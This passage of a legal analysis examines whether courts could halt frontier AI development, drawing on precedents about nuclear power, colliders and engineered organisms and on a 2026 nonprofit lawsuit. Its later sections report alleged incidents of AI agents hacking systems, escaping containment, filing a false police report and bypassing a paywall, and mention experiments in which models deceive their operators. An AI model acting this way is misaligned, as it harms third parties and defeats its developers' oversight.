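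The group's victory was temporary. It next challenged a permit that the Environmental Protection Agency had issued for a test of genetically altered bacteria, and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Scientists sprayed the frost-fighting bacteria on California fields in 1987, and no disaster followed. The group had delayed the test by about three years and secured a more careful review without proving that the bacteria were dangerous.

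### Nuclear power

Courts had better evidence of danger in the cases about nuclear reactors than in those about colliders or potatoes, because everyone agreed that a bad reactor accident was possible. The Supreme Court still avoided deciding how likely one was.

In Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group (1978), people living near two planned nuclear plants challenged a federal law that capped total damages for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Companies would not have built reactors without the cap. The neighbors feared that an accident would cost far more and leave victims unpaid, and after hearing witnesses, a trial judge found that this was a real possibility. The neighbors had standing because of the plants' everyday effects, such as warmer lakes, rather than the accident they feared.

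The Supreme Court upheld the cap on liability for nuclear accidents nine months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It relied on experts' view that the chance of an accident large enough to exceed the cap was exceedingly small, and on Congress's promise to help if one occurred. The justices only had to decide whether Congress had acted rationally, so they could use the experts' view without testing it.

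That accident led to Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy (1983). The plant's owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor next to the ruined one, and residents argued that NEPA required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study how living beside it would harm their mental health. The justices accepted that anxiety can make people ill, but they held unanimously that the law covers only harms closely tied to a change in the physical environment, and that a risk is not a physical change. So even if an agency has to study how an accident would affect the neighbors, it does not have to study how the fear of one affects them. Judge Gillmor ended her opinion on the collider by quoting this case's statement that policy disagreements belong in "the political process". The case would be just as useful against someone whose injury is fear of AI.

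Two months after that decision, the Court decided Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and nobody had built a permanent place to store it. The commission nevertheless told its licensing boards to assume that buried waste would never leak, which environmentalists said was only a hope.

The Court unanimously let the assumption stand. The commission had admitted the uncertainty, held hearings on it, and offset its optimism about leaks by overestimating other releases. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must be "at its most deferential". Government lawyers have quoted those words ever since. Such deference makes some sense, because judges are poor at forecasting the next ten thousand years, but it also means that courts give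 the least scrutiny to an agency's most uncertain predictions.

Uncertainty doesn't excuse agencies from all analysis, though. In San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006), a California group worried that terrorists might attack a planned storage site for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The commission refused to consider this risk under NEPA, partly because nobody could calculate the probability of an attack. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the commission. The judges said its claim that the danger was too speculative to study was inconsistent with its hard work since September 11, 2001 to protect nuclear plants from terrorists. An agency can examine how an attack might happen and what it would release without calculating how likely it is.

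The Mothers for Peace case is the most helpful of the American precedents for people worried about AI, whose weakest point is usually the probability of disaster. Musk's expert, Stuart Russell, could not tell the jury about catastrophe because he relied on other people's probabilities. The Mothers for Peace could not supply a probability either, but they won because they were asking for a study, not a finding that an attack was likely. The commission then wrote a short additional assessment, concluded that the risk was insignificant, and won in 2011 when the group returned to the Ninth Circuit. Another federal appeals court has rejected the Ninth Circuit's view of terrorism.

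### Residual risk in Europe

Germany's constitution protects life and health, and German courts have held that the state must actively defend them, including against private companies. A German plaintiff can therefore argue that the government has a duty to act, whereas an American plaintiff usually has to find a statute that imposes one.

The leading case concerned a reactor at Kalkar, West Germany, designed to produce more plutonium than it consumed. A nearby farmer challenged its permit, and a lower court asked the Constitutional Court whether the law behind the permit was valid. In 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld the law without evaluating the reactor itself. It held that officials may license a plant only if, according to the latest science and technology, serious damage is practically excluded. The court reasoned that nobody can exclude such damage absolutely, and that a country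 that insisted on this would have to give up most technology. It called the remaining uncertainty "residual risk", which all citizens have to bear. The builders finished the reactor but never started it.

The collider case was the hardest test of this rule. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometers from CERN, feared that the collider could destroy the planet in less than five years. She asked the courts to make Germany, a member of CERN, press for lower collision energies. Germany's Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), did not make her wait for a full trial in the lower courts, because by then the collider would have reached the energies she feared and the loss of her rights would be final.

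The court then set out a standard more favorable to plaintiffs than the American one. The greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. Any possible "apocalyptic" consequences of a scientific project must be practically excluded. If experts seriously discuss a way the project could cause catastrophe, or at least can't rule it out, the state must take precautions and end any participation of its own.

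She lost anyway. The judges found that even the scientists on her side claimed only that nobody had disproved their theory, which rested on many uncertain premises that most physicists thought impossible. They reasoned that if the state had to refute every warning by experiment, officials could no longer tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies", and large experiments could never begin. They also said that weighing a scientific controversy was the government's job, and that courts could only check whether it had done so responsibly. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court as saying she could not give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

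She continued in the lower courts, and in 2012 an appeals court in Münster rejected her claim. It ruled that "objectively" there was no evidence to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012). This was the closest any of the collider rulings came to a finding on the science.

Someone suing Germany over AI would have a better argument than she did. Many AI researchers say that catastrophe is possible and describe how it might happen, so their warnings would be hard to dismiss as isolated. But the plaintiff would also have to show that the state had done nothing, or that its measures were plainly useless. The government could easily respond by pointing to the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to assess the serious risks of their most powerful general-purpose models.

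The opposite situation arose in the European Union, where officials acted and a company objected. In 1998, the EU banned several antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Regulators feared that bacteria would become resistant in animals and spread to people, and that related human medicines would stop working. Pfizer, the only maker of one of these additives, sued. It could point out that the EU's own scientific committee had not found enough evidence for a ban.

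The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the ban in Pfizer Animal Health v. Council (2002). It applied the precautionary principle, which allows a government to act against a serious danger before scientists are sure of it. The court held that officials can't act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture, but they don't have to wait until research proves that the danger is real. They need a scientific assessment that is as thorough as possible and adequately supports the concern. They may also depart from their advisers' opinion if they give scientific reasons of similar quality.

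Unlike the American collider judges, the Pfizer court went through the studies and the committee's report at length, though only to decide whether the regulators could reasonably have been worried. Under this test, a law that rested only on a thought experiment about superintelligence could be struck down. A law based on experiments in which models deceive their operators would have a better chance, even if nobody could say how often this happens in ordinary use. The Pfizer decision allows a government to act but does not require it to. When Wagner and Sancho tried to use the precautionary principle in Hawaii, Judge Gillmor told them that it was not American law.

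### Skipped steps and unproved dangers

| Case | What people feared | Evidence | Ground of decision | Did the court reach the science? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mack, 1978 | Escape of engineered bacteria | Sworn statements, impact statement | Agency took a hard look | Briefly |
| Duke Power, 1978 | Accident costing over $560 million | Testimony, expert risk estimates | Damages cap was rational | No, relied on experts |
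| Kalkar, 1978 | Reactor accident | General knowledge of reactor risks | Law required enough safety | No |
| Metropolitan Edison, 1983 | Harm to health from fear | Residents' claims of distress | NEPA doesn't cover fear of a risk | No |
| Baltimore Gas, 1983 | Leaks of buried waste | Agency's hearings and estimates | Deference to agency | Only to check the agency's reasoning |
| Heckler, 1985 | Spread of engineered bacteria | Agency's own records | Missing assessment | No |
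| Mothers for Peace, 2006 | Terrorist attack on spent fuel | Agency's own security work | Refusal to study the risk | No |
| Sancho, 2008 and 2010 | Destruction of the Earth | Sworn statements, safety review | No major federal action, then no standing | No |
| German collider case, 2010 | Destruction of the Earth | Minority theories, government's assessment | Complaint not substantiated | Only to compare the two sides' claims |
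| Pfizer, 2002 | Drug-resistant infections | Studies, scientific committee's report | Regulators had adequate support | Yes, to review the regulators |

People who feared a technology won twice, in Heckler and Mothers for Peace. Both times, an agency had refused to do an analysis or had barely tried. Where the agency had done the analysis, as in Mack and Baltimore Gas, it won even though its critics could point to real uncertainty. None of these plaintiffs persuaded a court that the disaster they feared was likely. Judges came closest to accepting a danger in Pfizer, where a government asked them to and they upheld the ban.

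Ten well-known cases are not a random sample, but the judges' reasons suggest that the pattern is no accident. To find that an agency skipped an assessment, a judge has only to look for the assessment. To find that bacteria will spread or a black hole will grow, the judge has to choose between experts on a subject that only the experts understand. **An outsider who asks for an analysis can win without knowing the answer, while one who asks for a permanent ban has to prove it.**

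Such a victory is limited because the agency can do the missing work and carry on, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did after Mothers for Peace. Still, the added analysis can reveal a problem, and it gives critics something specific to dispute. The delay is also more useful when knowledge is improving quickly.

### Why this route is narrow for AI

A lawsuit over a skipped step needs a law that requires the step, and few such laws cover AI. Federal law does not generally require a company to get a license before it trains or releases a model. Without a license or some other federal decision, there is no major federal action for an agency to assess. NIH had to approve the potato experiment, but nobody in the government has to approve an ordinary new chatbot. This is one reason the four nonprofits in San Francisco are suing the companies themselves, under an unfair business practices law.

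NEPA does apply to some data centers. A company that wants to build one on federal land needs permission from a federal agency, which may have to study the project's effects on water, air and power supplies. Opponents could use that requirement to win a delay. But the agency would study the effects of the building, not the chance that a model trained inside it will escape human control. Congress also amended NEPA in 2023 to exclude private projects with little or no federal funding where the agency can't control the outcome, which would have made the collider case even easier to dismiss.

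A few newer laws do require companies to analyze AI risk. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks and to report the results when they release a new frontier model. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. The European Commission enforces the equivalent duties in the EU's AI Act. In both places, an outsider can complain to the regulator but can't bring the kind of suit that the Foundation on Economic Trends brought against NIH.

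Two recent Supreme Court decisions changed how judges review agencies. In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The justices ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

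The change could help either side in an AI case. If a regulator used an old law on dangerous products to demand safety tests from AI developers, a company could ask a judge to rule that the law doesn't cover software, and the judge would no longer defer to the regulator's reading. If the regulator instead said that the law gave it no duty to study AI, a safety group could challenge that reading on equal terms. But Loper Bright applies to interpretations of law, not predictions about technology. If an agency predicts that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, the judge must still be deferential under Baltimore Gas.

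The Supreme Court went further in the agencies' favor in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit found the statement inadequate because the board had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. It told judges to give agencies substantial deference about how much detail to include and how far to trace a project's effects, and said that an agency does not have to study projects that are separate in time or place. It also said that a faulty statement does not automatically undo the approval. In Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms (2010), the Court had told judges not to assume that a NEPA violation calls for an injunction.

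Heckler would probably still be decided the same way, at least on the main point, because NIH had written no assessment at all. A group that challenges an assessment as too thin now has a much harder case. An agency that approves a power line for a data center could also cite Seven County to argue that it need not assess the models trained there because they are a separate project. Outsiders could use the skipped-step argument against AI itself only if a legislature required a risk assessment before a model's training or release and let them sue when it was missing.

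## How likely must a catastrophe be before a court orders a stop?

When no law requires a government agency to study the risk first, people who want to stop an AI project have to ask a judge for an injunction forbidding it. They usually want the injunction before trial, since the disaster might happen first. A Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI argued in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that "it may be too late if we wait".

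Most American courts ask whether the harm is likely. In a smaller group of decisions, courts also consider how bad the harm would be, and accept a lower probability if it would be very bad. Under the second approach, a judge could stop AI development over a small risk of extinction or, if the approach is taken literally, over almost any risk, however tiny.

### "Likely" in federal court

The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008). Environmental groups said the sonar that the Navy used in submarine-hunting exercises off Southern California could injure whales. The Ninth Circuit had held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough if the plaintiffs had a strong case. The Supreme Court called that too lenient. Plaintiffs must show that they will probably win the case and will probably suffer irreparable harm without the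 order. They must also show that the order would help them more than it would hurt the other side, and that it would serve the public interest.

The justices didn't say what percentage counts as likely, but most people would take it to mean more than half. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of a very bad outcome falls short of that. A preliminary injunction also protects the plaintiff only until the case is decided, so only the risk before then is relevant. If the risk were constant and added up to 25 percent over 20 years, the chance of disaster in any six months would be about 0.7 percent.

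A plaintiff could reply that the irreparable step comes before the disaster. If a company released a dangerous model's weights, the files needed to run it, no later order could get them back. The plaintiff would then have to prove that the release was likely before trial and that it would lead to disaster. The first point is easier to prove than a likely disaster before trial, but the second is still hard.

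The plaintiff's chance of winning matters as much as the danger. Elon Musk failed on this point when he tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that whether his donations had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", which was not enough to show that he would probably win. She also thought the whole case wouldn't be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. With waits that long, a preliminary halt to AI development could last for years.

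Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms (2010) applied similar rules to an order issued at the end of a case. The Agriculture Department had approved alfalfa that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup, but had not first written an environmental impact statement. Growers of conventional alfalfa seed and environmental groups sued, fearing that bees would carry the altered genes into conventional crops. The trial judge canceled the approval and banned almost all new planting nationwide until the department finished the statement.

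The Supreme Court threw out the ban by seven votes to one. The department might have allowed planting only in a few remote places, with wide gaps between fields, and the farmers had not shown that such a limited approval would probably hurt them. If the department allowed too much, the farmers could sue again. The ban was also unnecessary, because canceling the approval had already made planting illegal.

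An AI company could cite Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms to argue that a judge should not forbid all new models when careful development might be safe. But the Supreme Court assumed in that case that the farmers could sue again, and that the alfalfa seeds could not be sold without federal approval. AI companies don't need a federal approval that a judge could cancel, so an injunction may be the only way to stop them.

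### California weighs the two together

California's state courts use a more flexible test. A judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much each side would suffer from the wrong interim order. A plaintiff who is strong on one of these factors can be weaker on the other. In Butt v. State of California (1992), a school district near San Francisco ran out of money and planned to close six weeks early. The state's highest court upheld an order requiring the state to keep the schools open, largely because the children could not get the lost weeks back.

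The plaintiff must have some possibility of winning, however terrible the feared harm. A California appeals court also wrote in 2000 that an injunction "cannot issue in a vacuum based on the proponents' fears". It wanted evidence of a realistic prospect that the defendant would do what the injunction would forbid. AI companies openly plan to build more capable models, so plaintiffs could easily prove that part, and the dispute would be over whether those models would cause the feared harm.

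California courts give governments a presumption that private groups don't get. If the state or a city seeks an injunction under a law that provides for one, and shows that it will probably win the case, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

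Private plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction in California must also normally post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Public agencies are exempt. If a halt would cost AI companies billions of dollars, the bond could be more than any nonprofit could afford.

### A smaller chance of a greater harm

In Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA (1975), a court acted on a danger that nobody had proved to be likely. The company processed iron ore in Minnesota and dumped 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained asbestos-like fibers, which had reached Duluth's drinking water. Scientists knew that asbestos could cause cancer in workers who breathed it, but not whether drinking these fibers or breathing lower levels of them would also cause cancer. Trial judge Miles Lord ordered the plant to close immediately.

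The Eighth Circuit suspended that order two days later. In its full decision, the court found that the evidence did not show that harm was more likely than not, but did justify "a reasonable medical concern". It ordered the company to clean up its air emissions and move its waste disposal to land within a reasonable time. The plant, which employed more than 3,000 people, kept running. It stopped dumping into the lake in 1980.

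A year after Reserve Mining, the D.C. Circuit decided Ethyl Corp. v. EPA. Makers of lead additives challenged a rule that reduced the lead in gasoline, arguing that the Environmental Protection Agency had not proved that lead from cars had hurt anyone. The court upheld the rule five to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the agency could find a danger in "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as in a greater risk of a lesser harm.

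These decisions are of limited help to people suing over AI. In both, a statute let the government act against pollution that would "endanger" health, and the judges were interpreting that word. In Ethyl, they were also reviewing an agency's decision rather than issuing an order of their own. A judge with no such statute has less freedom to accept a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe.

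Judges have suggested the same trade-off in cases without such a statute. In Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services (1981), an Illinois village wanted to close a chemical waste dump above an abandoned coal mine. An expert had testified that the chemicals could mix and explode. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the dump and remove the waste because it thought serious harm was highly probable. In a separate opinion, Justice Howard Ryan argued that this standard was too strict and that courts should require a lower probability when the potential harm is severe. No other justice joined his opinion, but a plaintiff suing over extinction would want a court to adopt his approach.

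In 1979, the U.S. government sued to stop a magazine called The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously violate the magazine's freedom of speech, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He stopped the article, under a law that authorized such orders. About six months later, a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published its article. No catastrophe followed, but one would expect that even if there had been a small risk.

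### Posner's formula

Learned Hand's formula for negligence, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm, can be adapted to injunctions. Judge Richard Posner did this in American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. He wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. The dissenting judge, Luther Swygert, thought the formula gave false precision to a judgment that depends on fairness. Posner's court soon explained that the formula summarized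 the traditional test and did not replace it.

In a case about AI risk, the probability of catastrophe is part of Hp, which equals the size of the loss multiplied by how much the order would lower the chance of it. P is easily mistaken for that probability, but it concerns the law and the evidence.

Suppose a group asks a judge to stop the leading companies from training more capable models for six months. The group has a 10 percent chance of winning at trial, and the halt would cost the companies $50 billion that they could never recover. (This example uses invented numbers and treats harm to the public as harm to the plaintiff.) The right side of the formula is 0.9 × $50 billion, or $45 billion. The left side is 0.1 times the expected loss that the halt would prevent, so the halt is justified only if that loss is more than $450 billion. How much the halt has to lower the chance of disaster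 depends on how large a loss the disaster would cause.

| Disaster | Assumed loss | Smallest reduction in probability that justifies the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Huge cyberattack | $1 trillion | 45 percentage points |
| Engineered pandemic | $10 trillion | 4.5 percentage points |
| Extinction, counting 8 billion people at $5 million each | $40,000 trillion | About 1 in 89,000 |
| Extinction, counting a trillion people in all | $5 million trillion | About 1 in 11 million |

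Amodei's estimate, spread over 20 years, gave a 0.7 percent chance of disaster in six months. A halt would postpone much of that risk rather than remove it, so suppose it removes a tenth, or 0.07 percentage points. That reduction is far too small to justify the halt if the disaster is a pandemic, but it is more than 60 times what is needed if the disaster is extinction, even without counting future generations.

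### An enormous loss decides everything

Once the loss is that large, the other factors hardly affect the result. With the same 0.07-point reduction and $40,000 trillion at stake, the formula would justify the halt even if the group had only about a 1 in 560 chance of winning. A judge who followed it would shut down an industry for a plaintiff who was almost certainly wrong about the law.

The companies can use the same trick. They might say that a halt would let a less careful developer take the lead, and that this would raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. That adds $4 trillion to the harm on their side. With the group's chance of winning back at 10 percent, the formula now rejects the halt, by about $3.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Nobody could say with any confidence whether the true figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, yet the result depends on it. **With an infinite or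 nearly infinite loss on each side, the formula mostly compares two guesses.**

One way to avoid this is a threshold, a minimum probability that the plaintiff must prove before the judge considers the size of the loss. The federal requirement that harm be likely works this way. It excludes far-fetched disasters, but if "likely" means more than half, a judge would also have to ignore a 49 percent chance of extinction. A lower threshold, such as 1 percent, would seem more sensible for a danger that severe, though no court has adopted one. It would also give companies an odd incentive, because five of them could each add half a percentage point of risk and claim to be below the limit, even though their combined risk exceeded it.

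Another reply is to demand evidence of a mechanism, by asking how the disaster would happen and which steps someone has observed. In Reserve Mining, the fibers were in the drinking water and asbestos was known to cause cancer in workers, but no one had proved that residents were exposed to enough of it. The collider plaintiffs proposed a series of theoretical steps, none of which had been observed. A claim that AI agents will attack computer systems is now much more like Reserve Mining, because agents have already done it. A claim that AI will kill everyone is somewhere in between. Experiments and incidents support some of the early steps, such as models escaping from a test environment, but not the later ones.

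This test doesn't produce a number, which is probably an advantage. But it can be unfair to plaintiffs if only the catastrophe itself could conclusively prove their claim.

The judge can also issue a narrower order. If requiring independent safety checks and stronger containment would cost the companies $500 million instead of $50 billion, the formula would require the order to prevent an expected loss of only $4.5 billion. If the order lowered the risk by the same 0.07 percentage points, the $10 trillion pandemic would be enough to justify it, without counting extinction. This seems the best of the three replies because the judge doesn't have to rely on enormous numbers or choose a cutoff for them. The Eighth Circuit did something similar when it let the plant keep running but made the company change where it put the waste.

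### The suit against five AI companies

Four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco on November 12, 2026: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to forbid Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of filing. They separately ask the judge to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026)).

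The claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Despite its name, the law isn't limited to disputes between competitors. A private plaintiff can get an injunction or the return of money, but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

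- letting AI build better AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement;
- trying to create AGI, or AI far smarter than people;
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe;
- using models that break into computers belonging to others;
- using models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The first three are mostly about the future. The complaint's best evidence concerns the last two, which describe things that have allegedly happened. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, hundreds of agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out for days. The nonprofits also say that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts.

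These incidents range from getting past a paywall, which is far from a catastrophe, to hundreds of agents breaking out together, which is a failure of containment. The press reports cited for the four smaller incidents involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The nonprofits would need separate evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX, since a judge can't restrain one company merely because another's agents broke out.

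As evidence of the larger danger, the nonprofits rely on statements by the companies and their executives. Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". A Google DeepMind paper said that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Two days before the suit, Anthropic amended the registration statement for its planned share sale. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover.

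In Posner's terms, the filing is evidence about the size of the loss, and Amodei's 25 percent is evidence about its probability. The nonprofits can probably use such statements against the company that made them without calling an outside expert. But companies list every danger they can think of in securities filings, since investors may sue over one they left out, and the filing contains no claim that a catastrophe is probable. Amodei's number doesn't measure how much safer the world would be if five companies stopped and others continued, which a judge weighing an injunction needs to know.

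In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the 63-page complaint persuasive about present problems of control but much less so about the order it seeks. He also objects that it treats incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, after trials have shown what the drugs do. The nonprofits could answer that nobody has run a comparable trial of a model more capable than any that exists.

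### Money or property

Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011), shoppers said they had bought locks because the packages read "Made in U.S.A.", although some parts were foreign. California's Supreme Court let them sue because they had paid for something they would not otherwise have bought, and even a small economic loss was enough.

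The nonprofits have a good precedent for their claim about diverted resources in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), even though they did not buy anything on false pretenses. Aetna, a health insurer, allegedly punished doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours advising doctors and trying to change the policy. The California Supreme Court held that this staff time could count as lost money or property if the association spent it to counter a threat to its mission rather than to prepare for the lawsuit.

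That theory would probably fail in federal court, but California's judges can accept it. The nonprofits still have to show what they gave up and why. A group that normally protects children online and had to move staff to AI agents has a fairly natural argument. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risk, so a lawyer for the companies would ask what it diverted resources from. Much of the nonprofits' spending may also be a response to models that don't exist yet, whereas Aetna's policy already applied to the association's members.

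If one group passes this test, the case can probably go on. Swenson reported that the nonprofits blame each company's models for the diversion. This matters because each defendant can argue that it didn't cause any of the diversion.

### Which law have the companies broken?

A practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates some other law, so the nonprofits have to name another law that makes AI development illegal.

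The plaintiffs accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). California defines a nuisance broadly as anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property, and a public nuisance is one that affects a whole community. Courts have expanded the category before. In 2017, a California appeals court held that paint companies had created a public nuisance decades earlier by promoting lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. But that paint was already on the walls and putting children at risk, whereas a more capable model that nobody has trained isn't injuring anyone's health.

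The hacking incidents come closer to a specific crime, but California's main computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gets into a computer without permission. OpenAI will presumably argue that it didn't know what its agents were doing, and the allegation that it took days to find out supports that argument. A judge would have to decide whether a company that keeps running agents after many such incidents is acting "knowingly".

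The nonprofits can also argue that the practices are "unfair" even if no other law forbids them. California courts disagree about what "unfair" means. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, which would let the nonprofits bring in nearly everything they say about catastrophe. The judge would then face the same comparison as in Posner's formula, and the same temptation to let an enormous loss decide it. Other courts require a connection to a policy that the legislature has already adopted.

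The companies will probably point to SB 53, the California law that makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. They can argue that if the legislature chose disclosure, a judge shouldn't impose a ban. This is a good political argument but probably not a complete legal defense. The state's Supreme Court held in Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999) that the Unfair Competition Law can't forbid what another law clearly permits, but that a law doesn't permit something merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 requires reports about new models but has no provision making every model lawful.

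### Speech, federal law and policy

The companies could also argue that the order violates the First Amendment. Courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, and a ban on releasing a chatbot might keep the company and its users from expressing or receiving ideas. Judges are especially suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance. But in 2003 California's Supreme Court held that a judge could forbid people to post code for copying DVDs, because the order protected a trade secret and had nothing to do with the code's ideas. By that reasoning, an order against training a model over a certain size would be easier to defend than an order about what a model may say. An order against publishing research on self-improving AI would be much harder to defend.

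Federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, looks like a weaker defense for now. Swenson wrote on the day of the suit that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI, and a president's preference for fast development doesn't override California law. EconoTimes reported that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but has no deadline or penalty. Congress could pass a law overriding California's at any time, and the companies would have more reason to request one if they started losing in court.

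A California judge can decline to hear a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if deciding it would require setting complex economic policy or doing a regulator's job. In a 2007 case about nursing homes that allegedly had too few nurses, a state appeals court abstained partly because judges would have had to monitor staffing levels that a state agency already oversaw. The US Supreme Court gave a similar reason in 2011 when it rejected a suit by several states to cap power companies' greenhouse gases under federal nuisance law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that judges "lack the scientific, economic, and technological resources an agency can utilize".

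In both cases, though, a regulator already had the power to deal with the problem. No agency licenses frontier AI models, so the nonprofits' best answer may be that a judge who abstains would leave the decision to the companies. The companies' best answer is that deciding how fast the country should develop its most important new technology is very far from a judge's ordinary work.

### Could a judge enforce the freeze?

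An injunction has to be clear enough that the defendant knows what would put it in contempt. The term "more capable" isn't clear enough, because a new model might be better than the old one at programming and worse at chemistry. An update that makes a model better at refusing dangerous requests might also raise its scores on other tests. The companies could ask the judge to rule on each case, but the judge would then have to oversee the testing of models.

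The ban on autonomous AI research has the same difficulty. It is unclear whether a model is directing the research when it designs an experiment and an engineer approves it. A company could technically comply with the order by having a person click a button to approve each experiment.

The nonprofits could fix some of this by asking for a measurable limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, or for an independent monitor. A cap on computing power would still miss a smaller model that became dangerous through better methods. Courts have supervised complicated businesses before. Judge Harold Greene oversaw the breakup of the telephone company AT&T for more than a decade, although AT&T had agreed to it.

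The freeze also fits the evidence badly. It would let the companies keep using today's models, which allegedly did the hacking, and would forbid a new model even if it were safer. An order to keep agents off the open internet during security tests would directly address the July attack, and a judge could enforce it by inspecting the test environment.

Judges have restrained OpenAI when the order was specific enough that nobody needed an expert to tell whether the company had obeyed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025) granted emergency relief to Cameo, which sells celebrities' personal videos and objected to OpenAI's use of its name. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* describes a similar order over a name for hardware. A state judge also kept an alleged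 stalker's ChatGPT account locked for about three weeks.

### Florida's motion and the companies' response

Florida has asked for an order stricter than a name change but less strict than a freeze. Its Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging violations of the state's law on unfair practices and a public nuisance. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors from ChatGPT.

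The motion presents the companies' warnings as consent to an injunction. It calls this "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it" and says they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*. If a court accepted this argument, it would count less harm to OpenAI in Posner's formula. But an executive who wants the whole industry to slow down hasn't agreed that his company should stop alone while its rivals catch up.

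The nonprofits' suit avoids that problem by naming five companies, though it leaves out developers in China and elsewhere. Florida has an advantage because a state doesn't have to show that it lost money. The eight other states that sued OpenAI in October want an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reported. If nobody knows how to ensure that, the order would be a ban in practice.

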